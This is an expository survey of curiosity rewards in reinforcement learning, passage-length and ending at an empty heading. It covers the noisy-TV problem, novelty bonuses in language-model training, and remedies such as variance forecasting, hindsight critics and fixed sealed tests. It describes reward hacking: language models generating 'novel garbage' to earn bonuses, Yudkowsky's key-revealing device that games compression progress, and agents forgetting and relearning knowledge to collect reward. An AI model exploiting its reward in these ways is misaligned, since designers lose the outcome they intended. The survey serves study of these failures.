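In 2025 and 2026, several teams used similar bonuses to train language models. In a common method for improving a model's reasoning, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model tends to settle on a few familiar approaches, and the researchers hope a novelty bonus will make it try others.

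Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Count Counts* that when a language model picks a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added. The environment therefore adds no noise, as a television showing random static would, but the model can produce its own by picking tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, so a model that does this will hardly ever repeat itself.

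Exact counts would therefore treat almost every solution as new. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead summarised each solution as a list of numbers and used a hash to sort the lists into cells. Most solutions landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

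bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | text so far)

T is the number of tokens in the solution. The bonus is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. Nonsense scores very high on it. Dai and colleagues warn that the model might produce strange but poor answers to earn the bonus. They call this reward hacking, which means maximising the reward as written at the expense of the outcome its designer wanted.

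The researchers capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that a wrong answer's negative reward can't become positive just because the answer is unusual. They also lowered the weight of the bonus during training. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, averaged 48.2% on four sets of mathematics problems after ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. With the cap but a constant weight, it averaged 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. The cap may have prevented harm, but the model gained from the bonus only when the researchers phased it out.

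Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied random network distillation to the model's internal activations for a solution instead of to a game screen. Giving the novelty bonus for every solution made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage", so they gave it only for correct solutions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits its surprise bonus to correct solutions. It measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model, so that the standard of novelty doesn't shift as the model learns.

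Even with this restriction, all three small models that Punjwani and Goldblum tested scored slightly lower on mathematics with the bonus than without it. Qwen3-4B, for instance, averaged 62.2% instead of 62.6%. The bonus also lowered results on general knowledge, logic and following instructions to below their starting level. Those drops were modest, but a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure them and can't reverse them.

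Their remedy was to train separate copies of the model, an explorer that receives the novelty bonus and a student that never does. For each problem, the student learns only from the shortest explorer solution that is correct, finishes within a length limit and doesn't get stuck repeating itself. The student then trains for correctness alone, and the cycle begins again. With the same total amount of reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-4B student reached 66.5%.

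The filter was essential to this result. In a test with a smaller model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a student trained on unfiltered solutions scored 49.8%, about the same as after ordinary training, while one trained on filtered solutions scored 52.8%. Much of what the explorers produced was worth discarding. At the highest bonus weight, an explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers over repeated attempts at the same problem, compared with 8.9 for the original model. Each problem has only one correct answer, so the extra answers were wrong, even though the bonus had rewarded only correct solutions.

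Punjwani and Goldblum also replaced random network distillation with two other measures of novelty. The student's average fell by at most 1.6 percentage points and stayed higher than with ordinary training. The choice of measure seems to matter less here than in a maze with a television, probably because the check on the final answer removes most of the noise whichever measure is used.

But a correct solution can still contain irrelevant novelty. Zhang and colleagues measure novelty at each token by estimating how often a state has occurred. Every time it occurs, they flip a set of virtual coins, record the results as +1 or −1, and train a network to predict them. The network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state. The square of that average is 1 after one visit and, on average, 1/n after n visits, so the network's output can be used to estimate roughly how many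 visits there have been. They then discard most of the resulting bonus, keeping only the highest values, and only where several neighbouring tokens have them. They also exclude any programming code that the model writes while solving a mathematics problem without tools, because they regard it as noise. The code might be as new to the model as an original argument, but the researchers decided in advance not to reward its novelty.

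## Which repairs stop an agent from watching noise?

The repairs that work best reward an agent only for what it can learn. A prediction-error bonus also rewards it for encountering noise it can't learn to predict. To separate the learnable from the noise, researchers have given agents explicit beliefs, forecasts of how noisy each situation is, explanations of outcomes after they happen, or a record of whether their errors are falling.

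### Entropy and information

An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. An information-seeking agent is rewarded for information gain, so it prefers actions whose results it expects to change its beliefs most. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that both agents explore effectively in a world without randomness, where every surprise comes from ignorance. In a world with randomness, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

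Suppose an agent flips a coin of unknown bias and at first considers every bias equally likely. The information it can expect from the next flip is

expected information = entropy of its forecast − average entropy if it knew the bias

The subtracted term is the noise, which would remain even for an agent that knew everything about the coin. The unit here is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The first flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the noise averages 0.50, which leaves 0.19 for the agent to learn. If half of the flips come up heads, the amounts develop like this:

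| Flips so far | Entropy of the next flip (nats) | Expected information about the bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

Over the first thousand flips, an information-seeker collects about 3 nats and an entropy-seeker about 690. The entropy-seeker also still has as much reason to flip again as it had at the start.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes browser demonstrations of both kinds of agent. In "Hooked on noise", the agent starts in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, next to a tile that produces random observations. The tile can produce so many different observations that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to find elsewhere. Two versions of the entropy-seeker stayed at the tile, while the information-seeker explored normally.

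Even without that tile, the information-seeker explored more of the maze. A dispenser in the maze gave a reward three quarters of the time, and the agents began without knowing the layout. After 200 steps, the information-seeker had visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles on average, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the entropy-seekers.

Aslanides also gave the agents a map and told them there was exactly one dispenser. After finding it, the information-seeker had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and covered 77.2% of the maze. The entropy-seekers covered about 66% because they stayed at the dispenser, the only unpredictable thing left. They also collected more reward than an agent designed to seek reward, which Aslanides could not explain.

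The definition of information gain affects the reward for a single observation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. On average this equals the distance between the old and new beliefs, but the two can differ for one observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin is fair and 10% sure that it has two heads. If the coin lands heads, the agent's confidence that it is fair drops to 82%. The agent has become less certain, so the difference in entropy is about −0.2 bits, but the distance between its old and new beliefs is 0.04 bits.

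An information-seeker needs a list of hypotheses that includes the possibility that something is random. Such lists grow quickly. If every tile of a 6-by-6 grid is either wall or floor, there are 2³⁶ possible mazes, or about 70 billion. The planning time of Aslanides's information-seeker grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter study an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that a program can approximate nearly optimal behaviour for this agent, in the sense that its answers eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell from the answers when this has happened.

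For images, researchers approximate the agent's beliefs with special neural networks or statistical models, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale. A common shortcut is to train an ensemble of several world models and reward the agent wherever their forecasts disagree. In front of a television, all the models should eventually forecast the same average picture, and the reward should disappear. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) warns that large models are hard to train as an ensemble and often agree too early. The reward then disappears even where the agent still has something to learn.

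### Forecasting the noise and subtracting it

An agent can do without a list of hypotheses if it learns how large its errors normally are in each situation. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call such a system an aleatoric mapping agent. Its world model has two outputs. One forecasts the average next observation, and the other forecasts the variance, meaning how widely the outcomes will spread around that average. The bonus is

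bonus = squared error − weight × predicted variance

with the variance added up over all the pixels. For the one-pixel television, the average is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, and the correct variance is also 0.25. With a weight of 1, the bonus falls to zero once the model has learned both numbers.

The model could escape all blame for its errors by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. To prevent this, training minimises

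squared error / variance + budget × log(variance)

A high predicted variance makes the first term small but the second large. With a budget of 1 and a squared error of 0.25, a variance of 1 gives a total of 0.25, and a variance of 0.05 gives about 2.0. The correct variance of 0.25 gives the lowest possible total, about −0.39.

Mavor-Parker's team tested the aleatoric mapping agent in small grid worlds of four and six rooms. One action did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random values. When this action was available, an ordinary prediction-error agent and an agent with random network distillation both visited far fewer states. The aleatoric mapping agent and an agent with an ensemble were almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the extra action showed random pixels, only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided a collapse.

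However, the results depended heavily on the budget. In the grid worlds, the team set it to 0.1, at which the formula's optimal variance is ten times the actual noise, and cut off negative bonuses at zero. The agent then found 92 new states with the television and 100 without it. With a budget of 1, the value in the standard statistical formula, it found 5 with the television and 85 without it. Results in *Super Mario Bros.* were less sensitive to the budget, but an unsuitable one still let the television trap the agent. The designer therefore has to tune the budget to the kind of observations the agent will receive.

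In *Bank Heist*, the game with the unplanned trap, adding a variance forecast to Pathak's curiosity module kept the agent from driving in and out of the maze forever. A version that predicted raw pixels learned that the police chase only drivers who rob banks, so it could explore undisturbed. It explored extremely well in two of its five runs and well in two others, but stopped exploring in the fifth.

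Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the variance forecast may be least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent needs it most. In Hou and colleagues' version of *MountainCar*, an agent using the method covered 33.0% of the combinations of position and speed without noise and 13.2% with noise. Agents using several other curiosity rewards covered about 90% without noise, so the method explored this world poorly even when there was no noise.

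### Separating luck from ignorance after the event

Jarrett and colleagues start from the observation that an unpredictable outcome can still be fully explained afterwards. Suppose someone bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. They couldn't have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, they can conclude that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't explain the loss even afterwards, and would learn something from another bet.

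Their method turns this into a bonus with the help of three networks. After each step, a generator looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers that stands for the luck involved. A reconstructor then receives the situation, the action and this list, and tries to reproduce the outcome. If the list could contain anything, the generator would simply copy the outcome into it, and the reconstructor would never make an error. So a third network, the critic, checks whether the list reveals which situation and action it came from. The bonus is

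bonus = reconstruction error / λ + dependence of the list on situation and action

where λ sets the balance between the two terms.

For the one-pixel television, the list can include "white" or "black". Either colour is equally likely every time, so including it reveals nothing about the situation, and it lets the reconstructor reproduce the picture exactly. Both terms are therefore zero. If the agent opens a door that always reveals a red wall, the list can't include "red wall" without revealing which door it was. The reconstructor has to learn what is behind that door, and the agent earns a bonus until the reconstructor has learned it.

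Jarrett's team prove that, for a small enough λ, the bonus is at least as large as the remaining distance between the agent's model and the real world. The bonus also disappears once the networks have learned everything, provided they can represent the world.

The team added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent that forecasts learned features of its observations, and compared the two versions in a maze with four moving obstacles. The agents received no task reward. When the obstacles moved at random, the original agent rarely got past the first two. When choosing to do nothing produced a layer of random pixels, it made that choice repeatedly. The new version explored the maze as well as it had without noise. An agent using random network distillation coped with the obstacles but did badly when it could produce noise at will.

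In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers made the game occasionally repeat the previous action. With the curiosity reward alone, the original agent's exploration stalled at once, while the new version found most of the rooms. Without the repeated actions, the two did equally well, so the protection did not hurt performance there. These comparisons rest on three runs each. The new version also did better in most of ten difficult Atari games, but with only one run per game.

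### Falling errors

The simplest reward for learning progress is the fall in error on an observation after the model trains on it once. In Schmidhuber's example of the boxes, noise earned no reward, but it can when the model is a neural network.

Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 for the one-pixel television, and the screen turns white. One training step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards white, to 0.55. The squared error on that same white pixel falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, and the agent receives the difference, about 0.05, as its reward. Then the screen turns black, the forecast moves back to 0.495, and the agent receives about 0.06. The agent gets a small reward at every step for adjusting to the last picture it saw, but it has learned nothing, since a forecast of 0.55 is slightly worse than 0.5 for the next random picture.

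Bhaskara and Wang tested this reward in their grid of learnable and noisy cells. It did far better than a reward for raw error but worse on average than moving at random, which is unusually effective in a grid without walls. The model's final error on the learnable half was 2.94 with the reward and 2.35 with random movement, and it was higher with the reward in four of the five pairs of runs. They explain that a single training step can greatly reduce the error in any cell, whether or not there is something to learn.

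Their alternative, Curiosity-Critic, starts from a reward that would be far too expensive to calculate. After every training step, it would measure how much the model had improved on everything the agent had ever seen. Suppose the model's error on one picture is 5 when the agent sees it, and later falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The improvements add up to

(5 − 4) + (4 − 2) + (2 − 1) = 5 − 1

If the agent doesn't discount the future, the steps in between cancel out, and each picture contributes its error when seen minus its error at the end of training. The agent therefore needs only those two numbers.

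The final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, also called a critic, estimates it. Each step works as follows:

1. The world model forecasts the picture in the current cell, and the agent records the error.
2. The world model trains on the actual picture.
3. The critic trains to predict the error that remains in that cell.
4. The agent receives the error from step 1 minus the critic's estimate, or zero if the result is negative.

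The reward would be an ordinary prediction-error bonus if the estimate were always zero, and a reward for one-step improvement if the estimate were just the remaining error on the latest picture. The critic averages over many visits and similar cells, which removes most of the accidental variation. It also learns quickly because it predicts one number per cell instead of 200 pixels. After 400 of the 35,000 steps, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true level.

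| What earns the bonus | Final error on the learnable half | Time spent there late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| New pictures (random network distillation) | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells (counts) | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| New cells (random network distillation) | 2.22 | 52.8% |
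| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Curiosity-Critic nearly matched an agent that knew the true noise level. Time spent in the learnable half explains only part of the differences in error. Bhaskara and Wang say visit counts did poorly because they wasted time on noisy cells, but random movement wasted even more time there late in training and ended with less than half the error. A simpler critic, which kept a separate average for every cell, spent only 32.0% of its time in the learnable half and still reached an error of 1.91.

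Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues designed, also trains a second network to estimate errors, but they are past errors instead of future ones. The agent updates its world model at regular intervals. Between updates, it stores its latest errors in a queue of fixed length, and the second network learns from them how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made in a given situation. The bonus is

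bonus = log(expected error of the previous model) − log(error of the current model)

The bonus is 0.69 whether the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.008 to 0.004. For the one-pixel television, both errors stay at 0.25, so the bonus is zero. The current model is tested on an observation it hasn't yet trained on, so the agent can't earn a bonus by adjusting to the last picture.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a larger reward could still come with a smaller gain.

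They also repeated a test from Mavor-Parker's team with images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random other digit. The new reward faded for both transitions after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's reward took about 400 steps to fade, and until then it was higher for the random digits.

In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when an unrelated photograph replaced its view whenever it stood still. Both were the best results in the comparison. Without noise, an agent rewarded for getting far from earlier states did slightly better.

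The protection had a larger drawback in *MountainCar*. Without noise, the new agent covered 76.5% of the combinations of position and speed, and four of the six rivals covered more, the best of them 91.2%. With noise, it covered the most, 67.0%, compared with 61.0% for an ensemble. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score after about 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. Bhaskara and Wang tested Curiosity-Critic only in the grid and didn't compare it with this method, aleatoric mapping agents or ensembles. It is therefore unclear which of the newer methods is best.

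### Patterns that are too hard for now

Suppose a screen shows the digits of π and the agent can't calculate them. An aleatoric mapping agent would learn to predict the average digit, 4.5, with a variance of 8.25, and its bonus would fall to zero. Curiosity-Critic would subtract the error that remains after training, which is nearly all of the error here, so little bonus would be left. Learning Progress Monitoring would give no bonus because the agent's predictions would not be improving. All three agents would leave the screen, just as they would leave a television showing random noise.

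An information-seeker would do the same if its list of hypotheses didn't include a program for π. If the list did include one, even a tiny initial probability would be enough for the agent to identify the digits. A random source produces the right digit one time in ten, so if the agent initially considers the π program a million times less likely than randomness, the two are equally likely after six digits. After nine, the program is a thousand times more likely. With Curiosity in Hindsight, the result probably depends on the critic. A weak critic would treat the digits as random, and the bonus would fade. A critic strong enough to detect that each digit follows from its position would keep the bonus high until the reconstructor learned the rule, which might never happen.

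Bhaskara and Wang consider it an advantage that their baseline includes everything the model can't learn, since a limited model should spend its time where it can improve. This is convincing for patterns the model will never learn. But there may be other patterns it can't learn yet, because it needs more practice or has to learn something else first, and its current error looks the same in both cases.

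The interval over which the agent measures its progress then matters. Suppose a model's error on some pattern falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 10,000 visits. From one visit to the next, it falls by 0.0001, which random variation will easily hide. Over 1,000 visits it falls by 0.1, which is much easier to detect. But an agent that compares errors over 1,000 visits also needs about that many to find out that it can't learn to predict a noisy television. And if the error doesn't fall at all for the first 2,000 visits, an agent using either interval may leave before the improvement begins.

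An agent that has left the pattern can still reduce its error on it by practising elsewhere. Suppose that error falls from 0.9 to 0.4 before the agent happens to return. Learning Progress Monitoring would give a reward of log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.8, if the second network still predicted the old error. Curiosity-Critic would subtract its outdated estimate of 0.9 from the current error of 0.4 and set the negative result to zero, so the agent would receive no reward there until the critic's estimate had fallen below the agent's error.

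## Can a reward for learning be exploited too?

An agent rewarded for learning will leave a noisy television, but it can still collect reward without learning anything worth knowing. The agent or someone else can set it puzzles that become trivial once the answer appears. It can also forget what it knows and learn it again. Both problems affect compression progress, the reward for finding a shorter description of everything the agent has observed.

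### Science and art as compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and does. It spends part of its computing time looking for a shorter program that reproduces this history, and it learns to choose actions that let it shorten the program by more bits.

Schmidhuber's main example is Newton's law of gravity. Recording the position of a thousand falling apples at every instant produces a long table of numbers. Someone who knows the law needs only the height and time at which each apple started to fall, and can calculate most of the rest. The law takes a few lines of code, so it saves nearly the full length of the table. Einstein's general relativity saved more bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. He calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

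Schmidhuber extends the idea to art. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode a thing, the more beautiful it is to that observer, and it stays interesting as long as that number is still falling. A song someone has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The best choice is a song with a pattern the listener hasn't learned yet but soon will. He explains jokes in the same way, and adds that when he learned to juggle, he saw himself grin in the mirror whenever he made progress. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal and proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

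Under this proposal, an agent gets no reward for studying white noise, because a thousand random bits take about a thousand bits to store however long the agent studies them. Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve other tasks.

### Revealing the key

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and said that it would lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies how to give AI systems safe goals, objected from the audience that an AI could score much higher with a device that works like this:

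1. The device generates a random key, which the agent can't see.
2. It produces a completely regular stream, such as a million 1s, and encrypts it with the key.
3. The agent observes the encrypted stream. It can't tell the stream from random noise, so it has to store a million bits.
4. The device reveals the key.
5. The agent decrypts the stream and stores a short description instead: a million 1s, encrypted with this key.

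If the key has 256 bits and the agent already has a program for the cipher, the new description might take 300 bits. The agent has saved 999,700 bits and receives a huge reward. The device then generates another key and starts again. From the second round on, the agent learns only one more random number in each round, which doesn't help it predict anything else.

Some accounting shows why this is close to the best the agent can do. Each observation costs some number of bits when the agent first stores it, and the agent earns reward by reducing that cost later. Over its whole life,

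total reward = bits that the observations cost on arrival − bits that the whole history takes at the end

If storing an observation never takes more bits than the raw data, the most rewarding observation takes its full length to store on arrival and almost no bits at the end. Noise takes its full length throughout, and a dark room takes few bits throughout, so neither earns much reward. The encrypted stream earns nearly one bit of reward for every bit observed, and no observation can earn more than one. Falling apples earn much less, because an agent that knows the law of gravity can already predict most of the next fall.

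In a 2016 talk, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky uses the case to show that the highest score often lies in a "weird corner" that the designer never considered. *Missing the weird alternative*, an article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes the mistake in reasoning. Comparing science with doing nothing is enough to show that science raises the score, but to show that an agent maximising the score will do science, one has to show that nothing else scores higher. Yudkowsky also warns that tests may not reveal the problem, because an AI that can't yet build such a device might do science until it can.

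The objection shows that compression progress has a degenerate optimum, but not that any particular agent will reach it. The agent has to find or build the device, and its learning algorithm has to be able to use the key. An agent in a simple grid world could do neither. Even a more capable agent learns from rewards it has already received, so it might keep making ordinary discoveries and never try encryption.

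### Agents that can't guess the seed

Looks (2010) makes a similar objection in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits. An agent that doesn't know the seed has to store all 2n bits. Once it reads the seed, it can store only the seed and the short generator program, which saves about n bits. A longer seed gives a larger reward, although Looks remarks that most people would find the exercise very uninteresting.

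The objection depends on whether the agent counts running time when it scores a description. If only length counts, the agent can describe the sequence briefly even before it sees the seed. It stores the first n bits or so, together with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description already takes only about n bits, so revealing the seed doesn't shorten it. An ordinary computer can quickly test the million or so possible 20-bit seeds, but no computer could test the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit seeds.

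Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that charges for time:

cost = program length in bits + log₂(running time)

One extra bit of program then counts as much as doubling the running time. Looks calculates that revealing the seed would save only about log n bits under this measure, but the calculation seems to leave out the stored beginning of the sequence. Trying every seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds n + log₂ n bits, and the stored beginning adds another n, because fewer bits could not identify one seed among 2ⁿ. The total is slightly more than for storing the whole sequence, so revealing the seed would still save nearly n bits.

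Looks concludes that the objection holds for agents too limited to try every seed, which are the agents Schmidhuber intended the reward for. The proposed remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. The agent would earn a reward for compressing books or images of faces, but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. Looks admits that this is less elegant. It also requires the designer to decide in advance which data are worth compressing.

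### Forgetting and learning again

An agent can also exploit a reward for learning when no cryptography is involved. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 3 for an unfamiliar room and 1 once the model has learned the room. If the agent then goes elsewhere for long enough, training on other things may overwrite what the model learned, as often happens in neural networks, and raise the loss back to 3.

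If the designer rewards only improvements, the agent earns 2 each time it relearns the room and loses nothing when it forgets. After 100 cycles it has collected 200, but its model is no better than after the first visit. If the designer also penalizes forgetting, the agent loses 2 when it forgets and earns 2 when it relearns, so each complete cycle adds up to zero.

Practical methods can have this loophole too. Curiosity-Critic, for instance, subtracts no reward while the model forgets a place the agent has left, so an agent could probably gain extra reward by returning to places the model has forgotten.

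Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared the two rewards over 20 runs in which a model cycled between better and worse states. On average, the model ended slightly worse than it began, with a loss 0.072 higher. The reward that also subtracted for declines came to −0.072, while the reward for improvements alone came to 1.417.

### A test the agent can't change

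Charging for losses works only if the designer measures every gain and loss on the same test. Mittal and Gupta therefore use a fixed test distribution, a source of test examples that stays the same throughout training. The agent can't choose the examples, alter them or train on them. After each update, it receives

reward = loss on the test before the update − loss on the test after it

Suppose the loss starts at 3.0 and goes to 2.2, then 2.6, then 1.5. The rewards are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.1. Their sum, 1.5, is the first loss minus the last, because the losses in between cancel out, as in the calculation behind Curiosity-Critic. Mittal and Gupta call this result telescoping and checked its proof by computer. Since the loss has a minimum, the total reward has a maximum, and the agent can't keep adding to it while its test performance stays the same. If the agent discounts future rewards, its return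 is the first loss minus a weighted average of the later losses, so the same maximum applies.

Schmidhuber also requires the agent to test its old and new programs on the same data, but those data are the agent's own history, which keeps growing. Every encrypted stream adds a million bits to the history, and with them another million bits of possible savings. With a fixed test, the streams add nothing to the test data, so when the device reveals a key, the agent's loss stays the same and the reward is zero, unless the test happens to contain messages encrypted with that key.

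The test can include noise without making the total reward unlimited. Suppose the test consists of the one-pixel television, and the loss is the model's surprisal in bits. A model that initially gives white a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 1.74. The correct forecast of 50% gives a loss of 1, the lowest possible. The total reward from the television is therefore at most 0.74 bits.

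A real test has a limited number of examples, so the loss measured on it differs somewhat from the true loss. If the difference is never more than 0.1, then at the start of training the model can look at most 0.1 worse than it is, and at the end at most 0.1 better. The total reward can then overstate the model's true progress by at most 0.2, however long training lasts. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, the difference shrank roughly with the square root of the number of examples, as theory predicts, so four times as many examples would about halve it.

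The guarantee fails if the designer rewards only improvements or if the agent can choose the data on which it is scored. It also becomes worthless if the model can memorise a reused test, because its measured loss can then fall while its true loss stays the same or rises. Large neural networks may be able to do this. Even on a sound test, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. An overconfident model can lower its loss by becoming less confident, without changing any answers. Mittal and Gupta count this as real progress because the model's probabilities have become more accurate.

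### Experiments with a fixed test

To see how much the choice of test matters, Mittal and Gupta measured an agent's progress both on the training data it had chosen and on a fixed test. Progress was 29 to 30 on the training data, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on the fixed test, so measuring on the training data overstated real progress about 40-fold. The ratio was about the same even with no bias in the choice of data, so choosing easy data can't be the whole explanation. The model was probably also earning reward for short-lived adjustments to whatever it had just seen. At the strongest bias, its performance on the fixed test got slightly worse.

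In another experiment, a model learned puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. There were 32 sources of puzzles, of which 24 followed learnable rules and 8 were random. Over 5,000 training steps, a scheduler decided which source to use next, favouring those that had brought more reward. The researchers kept the scheduler the same and changed only the reward. They also tried several ways of choosing sources without any reward. The results are averages over 20 runs:

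| How the sources were chosen | Final accuracy | Share of training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Pathak's curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Fixed rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Progress on the fixed test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Only learnable puzzles | 0.391 | 0% |

The reward for prediction error led the model to spend half its training on noise, although only a quarter of the sources were noisy. With the reward for progress on the fixed test, the model spent slightly less time on noise and became slightly more accurate than with uniform sampling. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow, but no reward could have gained much here, because even a scheduler that knew which puzzles were learnable improved on uniform sampling by only 0.015. The reward for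 progress on the fixed test achieved about three quarters of that gain.

Avoiding noise was not enough for good results. Pathak's module spent the least time on noise of all the rewards, but it led to the second-lowest accuracy, above only prediction error. A useful reward also has to direct training to the right learnable puzzles.

The scheduler chose from a list of puzzle sources, which is much easier than exploring an unknown world. It also needed a representative test before training began, and someone outside the agent has to decide what belongs in such a test. An explorer may not have one, and even with one, it would get no reward for a discovery that didn't improve its score. Mittal and Gupta warn that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a test covers everything its users care about.

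### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent can measure its progress on a problem only after working on it, so even an accurate measure comes too late to show whether an unfamiliar problem is worth its time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore defend a forward-looking version of compression progress, in which something is interesting if further effort is likely to make it more compressible. They consider the ability to predict this essential for AI systems that choose what to learn without human help, and ask whether past progress makes such predictions possible.

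They start with the shortest program that can produce some data within a given running time. A program that contains the first million digits of π can print them quickly but is very long, while one that calculates them is much shorter but takes more time. As the time limit rises, shorter programs become usable, and the length of the shortest one falls in sudden drops, each of which is a breakthrough.

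Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two common assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another breakthrough depends mainly on how recent the last one was. Each additional unit of waiting roughly halves the chance, so after ten units it is about a thousandth of what it was. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter very little. Many practical methods instead rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement.

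The units, however, are bits of program complexity rather than seconds or training steps, and each additional bit stands for an increase in running time that soon exceeds what a real computer could manage. To test the idea on a realistic scale, the researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems. The number of programs ranged from about 34 million to 2.3 billion, and each could run for up to 100,000 steps. Again, the longer it had been since the last breakthrough, the less progress remained on average.

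Expected progress depends on the assumed source of the data. Data from randomly chosen programs are more likely to contain hidden patterns than data whose bits were chosen at random. With 20 bits of possible compression left, the formula gives about 95 times as much expected progress for random programs as for random bits. A third assumption, which favours fast programs, implies almost no expected progress in theory, though the experiments suggested more.

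These results give an agent some reason to leave a screen showing the digits of π after a long time without progress. The agent will sometimes leave too early, because some data show patterns only after a long wait, but such data are rare under the researchers' assumptions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the whole history of progress matters more in structured fields, such as weather and living things. These seem to offer new regularities at many levels, so a long series of discoveries may suggest more to come, even after a pause.

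Yudkowsky's device would still attract an agent that followed this rule. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new observation especially interesting if it makes the agent's existing history easier to compress, and the key to an encrypted stream does this. If the device reveals a new key every minute, the last breakthrough is never more than a minute old, so the agent would correctly predict more compression progress and stay with the device.

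## By whose standard is watching noise a failure?

An agent that watches a noisy television forever may be following the policy with the highest return, which is all its learning algorithm optimises for. Anyone who calls this a failure or a hack is judging the agent by a standard other than the reward it is maximising.

### What the researchers measured

The standard differs between experiments. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and measured how often the agent reached its goal. Hou's team counted the combinations of position and speed that a car visited. Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the agent's world model predicted the learnable half of a grid, and the teams that trained language models counted correct answers. The agents' reward included reaching the goal and answering correctly, but not the other two measures.

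Whether watching noise counts as a failure can depend on the standard. The television lowered the success rate of the agent that lingered in the room with it, but judged by coverage alone, that agent was a better explorer than the goal-directed one.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take the designer's intention as the standard. They treat a written reward function as a proxy that gives evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought of lava, so a robot that takes her function literally drives through it. A function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour wherever she tested the robot, so her choice doesn't reveal which of the two she meant.

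A prediction-error bonus is ambiguous in a similar way, because the difference between rewarding error and rewarding learning may become obvious only when the agent finds a television showing random noise.

### What an observation is worth

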